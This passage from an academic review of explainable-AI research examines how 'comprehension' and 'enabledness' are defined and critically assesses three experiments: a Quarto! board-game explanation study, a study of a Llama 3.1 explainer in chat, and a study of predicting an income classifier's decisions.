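The paper treats prediction as evidence of both comprehension and enabledness. In the song program example, knowing what a changed line would make the program print is a sign of deeper comprehension, while in the bank-loan example, predicting the decision for a changed application is a sign of enabledness. Both tasks involve working out an output from a new input, so two researchers could follow the paper closely and still classify the same answer differently. They would have to agree on a rule before collecting data, for instance that a correct prediction counts towards enabledness and a correct reason for it towards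 comprehension.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, which Buschmeier and colleagues cite, avoid the difficulty by describing understanding as a set of abilities from the start. They propose six groups: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a chosen result, explaining, and designing such a system. Some abilities tend to demand more than others, but Speith and colleagues do not think that explanations should always aim for the most demanding ones.

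Their example is April, who applies for a job at a company that uses AI to rank applicants. To know whether she will get an interview, she must be able to predict the ranking. If the company rejects her and she wants to do better next time, she must be able to intervene by changing her application, which a counterfactual explanation can help her do. If she suspects discrimination, she must be able to assess whether a protected attribute such as her sex influenced the result. None of the four loan items tests this last ability, so an applicant could pass all of them and still be unable to judge whether the bank had treated her fairly.

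Speith and colleagues agree with Buschmeier and colleagues that the right test depends on the purpose. They also keep something close to the distinction between comprehension and enabledness. They place intervening and explaining on the same level, because a person can intervene without being able to put their knowledge into words, and can explain without the technical skill to change anything. An evaluator can therefore accept that all the evidence consists of abilities and still report separate scores. These scores describe different kinds of performance, but they don't show whether two separate mental states lie behind them.

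One objection is that people can show an ability without understanding, by parroting an explanation or guessing correctly. Speith and colleagues reply that someone who does this isn't really explaining or predicting. They recommend asking people to reformulate an explanation or to make predictions for a range of cases. They also think a sound test should exclude self-reports, which cannot separate a sense of understanding from the ability itself. Buschmeier and colleagues are less strict, with good reason, since researchers can detect overconfidence by comparing self-ratings with an objective score.

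Speith and colleagues grant that, on a demanding philosophical view, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a stronger version of their account, in which people understand something if and only if they have at least one of the relevant abilities. If recognising is one of these abilities, a client who knows only that "rejected" means no loan would already understand the decision. The more cautious version is better because it lets a researcher say which abilities a person has without claiming that any one of them is enough for understanding.

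The philosopher Maya Krishnan would drop the concept of understanding and check directly whether an AI system meets aims such as fairness. For the bank, this might mean counting how many rejected clients later get a loan. Speith and colleagues answer that specifying what explanations contribute to such aims requires an independent account of understanding. Clients might get loans because the bank relaxed its rules, so the count alone would not show whether the explanations had helped.

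Separate scores are therefore worth collecting, but researchers need evidence that they measure different things. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire that scores comprehension and enabledness separately after people have heard a board game explained. A difference between the two scores is informative only if both sets of questions are similarly difficult. Otherwise, people may score higher on comprehension just because its questions were easier.

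### What an explanation leaves open

A person can get two good scores and still have added false beliefs to the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. After seeing a counterfactual explanation, all nine could say which changes would raise the applicant's score. But seven also assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones in the original decision, which a counterfactual does not show.

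Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with two other types of explanation. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only a list of how much each feature had contributed to a score answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. A chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show, and then supplied one that could, raised the second figure to 65.7%. People did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand, so their ratings would not have shown the improvement.

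People's scores on the answerable questions rose to 80.4%, so the chatbot had not merely taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, which was the right response to six of the ten questions. That habit would have lowered their scores on the answerable ones. The finding about counterfactuals is less secure because it rests on the nine interviews. The loan test could still easily include a check of this kind, by asking the applicant whether her income or the repayment term mattered more to the rejection and allowing her to answer that she cannot tell.

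## What experiments using the distinction have found

Researchers connected with TRR 318 have applied the distinction in at least three experiments. In two, they scored comprehension and enabledness separately, once with human explainers and once with a language model. In an earlier one, they measured only how well people could predict an AI system's decisions, and classed this ability as deep enabledness. Rohlfing is not an author of any of them. Four of her co-authors on the model of understanding worked on the experiment with human explainers, and four worked on the one with a language model.

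### Three ways to explain a board game

In March 2026, Terfloth and colleagues reported an experiment in which 104 students heard an explanation of Quarto!, a board game that none of them knew. Two players take turns placing 16 pieces on a four-by-four board. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share one of these properties, but the opponent chooses which piece the player must place.

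The researchers treat the game as a technical artefact that has an architecture and a relevance. Its architecture is how it is built, meaning the pieces, the board and the rules. Its relevance is what it is for, mainly goals and tactics. One group heard mostly about architecture, another mostly about relevance, and a third about both, with explicit links between them. For example, the third group might have heard that, because players choose each other's pieces, they should not hand over a tall piece when three tall ones already stand in an open line.

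Five student assistants gave the explanations while posing as ordinary participants. They had a short training session but no script, and each explained the game in all three ways. The game was not on the table, so they had to put everything into words. The training was necessary because people do not balance architecture and relevance on their own. In an earlier experiment with 72 people, reported in *Navigating the dual nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), 60 to 72% of explainers' utterances were about architecture, even when the listener showed more interest in relevance.

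The researchers expected the architecture group to do better on comprehension, the relevance group to do better on enabledness, and the group with linked explanations to do best on both. To measure comprehension, they asked listeners to agree or disagree with 25 statements, 13 about architecture and 12 about relevance. To measure enabledness, they showed the listeners, who had never seen the game, six game situations and asked them to pick the correct answer from three to eight options. Each score was the share of correct answers.

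Neither comprehension (p = .500) nor enabledness (p = .087) differed significantly between the three groups. Here p is the probability of differences at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. The researchers then merged the architecture and relevance groups and compared them with the linked group. Enabledness was higher in the linked group (F(1,102) = 4.83, p = .030), and the type of explanation accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in enabledness scores (partial eta squared = .045). Comprehension still did not differ significantly (p = .349).

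Terfloth and colleagues conclude that linked explanations produced better enabledness than either of the other kinds, but their separate comparisons do not support this. The difference from the relevance group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .064), and the difference from the architecture group was not significant even without correction (p = .156). Terfloth and colleagues also justify merging these two groups partly by the groups' similar scores, which they could not have known in advance.

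It is also unclear whether the links made the difference. Architecture took up 71.7% of what explainers said in the architecture group, 26.0% in the relevance group and 44.4% in the linked group. The groups therefore heard different mixtures, but the linked group may not have heard more links. Coders labelled only 0.2% of the explainers' speech in that group as both architecture and relevance, about the same as in the other groups. This figure may miss many links, because a link can extend over several utterances. But listeners' scores also had no detectable relation to how often the conversation switched between architecture and relevance.

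The explanations also differed in length, averaging about four and a half minutes in the architecture group, eight and a half in the relevance group and seven and a half in the linked group. Extra time therefore cannot explain why the linked group scored higher than the relevance group, but it could explain an advantage over the architecture group.

### How far to trust the scores

The two tests were not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a test's items rank people, was .65 for comprehension and .49 for enabledness, out of a maximum of 1. As a rough estimate, about half of the variation in enabledness scores was noise. This is not surprising for a six-question test, but it makes small differences between groups hard to interpret.

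Several statements in the comprehension test were also too easy. If nearly everyone answers a statement correctly, it cannot show that one group understood more. Terfloth and colleagues also had to combine the statements about architecture and relevance into one score, because the answers did not separate into two dimensions. The architecture group may have known the rules better and the relevance group the tactics, with the two advantages cancelling out in the combined score. The researchers acknowledge both problems but still call the groups' outcomes "equivalent". That word is too strong, because they found no difference using a test that might have missed one.

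They take a more optimistic view of the enabledness result. Measurement error weakens effects, they argue, so a significant result from an unreliable test is best read as a conservative estimate. If a test has reliability $r$, one should expect a true difference $d$, in standard deviations, to appear as

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r}$$

With a reliability of .49, a true difference of 0.66 would on average appear as 0.46, which is the difference they observed.

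This reasoning is correct for the average of many repetitions, but not for a single result that matters because it is significant. With groups of 71 and 33 people, a difference has to reach about 0.42 standard deviations to be significant at the usual .05 level. If the expected difference were only 0.2, any significant result in the right direction would be at least twice that size. The observed difference only just passes the threshold, so it could well be an overestimate.

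The result also depends on excluding two people who failed an attention check. Excluding them is defensible, because their answers appeared to follow a pattern rather than respond to the questions. But when the researchers included them, the difference was no longer significant (p = .111), so the effect needs to be replicated before anyone designs explanations around it.

The researchers told the explainers to explain the game so that the listener could win, and afterwards offered each pair two rounds. They report no results from these games, although winning, or at least avoiding obvious blunders, would be more direct evidence of enabledness than answers to multiple-choice questions.

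Researchers also do not yet know whether the finding applies to anything more complicated than a board game. A follow-up project at Paderborn University will examine how people explain digital artefacts to one another.

### Conversations with a language model

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) replaced the human explainer with a chatbot. Of the 300 people who completed the study online, the researchers analysed the 277 who had kept to their assigned topic. Each person chatted for up to 15 minutes about Quarto!, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle.

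They tested only Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, an open model they chose partly so that others could reproduce the study. In one condition, they told the model in a single sentence to act as an explainer. In the other, they gave it longer instructions to use both monitoring and scaffolding, with definitions of each.

With the longer instructions, the model checked people's knowledge more often and gave shorter answers, and people wrote more messages and offered more explanations of their own. They also rated the model as more co-constructive, at 4.1 rather than 3.7 on a five-point scale. Test scores hardly differed between the longer and shorter instructions. The comprehension score is the average share of 14 agree-or-disagree statements that people judged correctly, and the enabledness score is the average share of five multiple-choice questions they answered correctly.

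| Topic | Comprehension, short instructions | Comprehension, long instructions | Enabledness, short instructions | Enabledness, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarto! | 73.3% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| Sleep cycle | 75.7% | 74.5% | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Black holes | 76.2% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| All topics | 75.1% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 69.5% |

None of the differences between short and long instructions is significant. For Quarto!, enabledness was higher with the longer instructions while comprehension was almost the same, which resembles the pattern in the board game experiment. But each of these groups had only 46 people, and for black holes, enabledness was slightly lower with the longer instructions.

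One might conclude from the table that people comprehended the topics better than they could apply them. But the two tests differ in how many points a person can get by guessing. Someone who guesses throughout the sleep tests can expect 50% on the statements and 30% on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options each. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share $k$ that they know follows from their score $s$ and the chance level $c$:

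$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With the short instructions, this gives 51% for comprehension and 50% for enabledness. The apparent gap of more than ten points almost disappears.

The two tests also overlap in content. One enabledness question about sleep asks for the order of the sleep stages, which a person can answer from memory. Another asks what alpha brain waves suggest about a sleeper's state, and one of the comprehension statements is about the role of alpha waves in falling asleep. Fichtel and colleagues adapted both tests from a questionnaire about Quarto!, where a game position gives people a decision to make. It is harder to say what someone should be able to do after an explanation of black holes. A physicist and a sleep physician checked the questions, but the paper gives no reliability figures for the adapted tests.

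The researchers tested objective understanding only after the conversation, to avoid hinting at what people should learn, so they cannot say how much anyone learned. People's ratings of their own comprehension rose from about 2.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, with almost the same increase in both conditions.

With the longer instructions, more people scored at both the high and the low end of the comprehension test. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the instructions helped some people but not others. This is possible, but they report no test of whether the wider spread was due to chance. They also found that people who gave more explanations themselves tended to score higher on comprehension. The correlation was weak (Kendall's tau = 0.16), and people who already understood the topic may have had more to explain.

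The model's explanations also adapted inconsistently. In 14 conversations with the longer instructions, people signalled that they had not understood something. The model's next explanations were on average simpler for sleep and black holes but 37.8% more complex for Quarto!, according to a standard readability index. The experiment shows little about how successful co-construction would affect comprehension or enabledness, because the model often did not achieve it. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the much more capable models that now exist may adapt better. Systems that can detect a hesitation or a puzzled look, which a text chat cannot convey, may also adapt better.

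### Predicting an AI system's decisions

Unlike these two experiments, an earlier study by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, examined explanations of an AI system's decisions. They trained a model to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year, using attributes such as age, occupation and investment gains. Participants then had to predict the model's classifications.

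The experiment had three phases. Participants first predicted the model's output for a set of people without any help, which showed how well they could do by intuition alone. They then worked through altered versions of these cases. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's answer, received explanations, and then made a prediction for a further variation. One group could choose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report. Finally, both groups predicted the model's output for the original cases again, without explanations.

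Some cases are harder to predict than others, so the researchers did not just count correct answers. They used a simple form of item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on a person's ability $\theta$ and the difficulty $b$ of the case:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The two groups did not differ significantly at the start, but the group that used the dialogue did better at the end (p = .004). Based on the reported statistics, a randomly chosen dialogue user would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The dialogue users did not rate their understanding significantly higher, and they were not more confident in their final predictions.

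This result is clearer than either of the others, but the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions by "work-life balance", an attribute that the researchers had filled with random values and that the explanations presented as the least important. These people may not have paid attention, or they may have read the explanations and misunderstood them. In the second case, the researchers removed some of the failures they were trying to measure, which would bias the comparison if one format produced more of these failures than the other.

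The 15 dialogue users who improved most asked more questions about the effect of changing a single attribute than the 15 who improved least. Yet both groups rated this type of explanation as the least useful.

Mindlin and colleagues describe the final score as a measure of deep enabledness, but intermediate enabledness would be a better label. Their description has some support, since participants had to manage without the explanations and had never learned the model's answers to the original cases. But Buschmeier and colleagues expect a test of deeper enabledness to involve new contexts or uses, and here both the task and the cases were familiar. The cases in the learning phase differed from the originals in only a few attributes, so a participant could often succeed by remembering a similar person.

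A preliminary study with 80 computer science students strengthens this doubt. The researchers used randomly selected test cases during the learning phase, and students had trouble applying what they had learned to cases that differed so much from the explained ones. The researchers then made the test cases more similar to the explained ones. This was reasonable for comparing two formats, because a test that everyone fails cannot show a difference, but it made the task easier in the respect that distinguishes deep from shallow enabledness. A stricter test would present unfamiliar combinations of attributes, or ask participants to change a person's details so that the model reversed its decision.

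### Whether the two forms come apart

Mindlin and colleagues scored only predictions in the income experiment, so it cannot show whether comprehension and enabledness vary independently. It did find that how well people could predict the model did not match how well they thought they understood it. In the chatbot experiment, the longer instructions had no significant effect on comprehension or enabledness, so the results are compatible with either two separate kinds of understanding or a single one.

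Only the board game experiment offers direct evidence of a separation between enabledness and comprehension, and that evidence is weak. Linked explanations had a significant effect on enabledness but not on comprehension. The linked group's advantage was 0.46 standard deviations for enabledness and 0.20 for comprehension, each with a standard error of about 0.21, so chance could easily produce the difference between the two effects.

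The researchers originally predicted that architecture would improve only comprehension and relevance only enabledness. That pattern would have been much stronger evidence that the two questionnaires measure different things, but it did not appear.

Its absence does not show that there is only one kind of understanding, because some of the statements were easy and the scores were unreliable. No correlation between the two scores was reported for either experiment that measured both forms. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because with reliabilities of .65 and .49, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only about .56.
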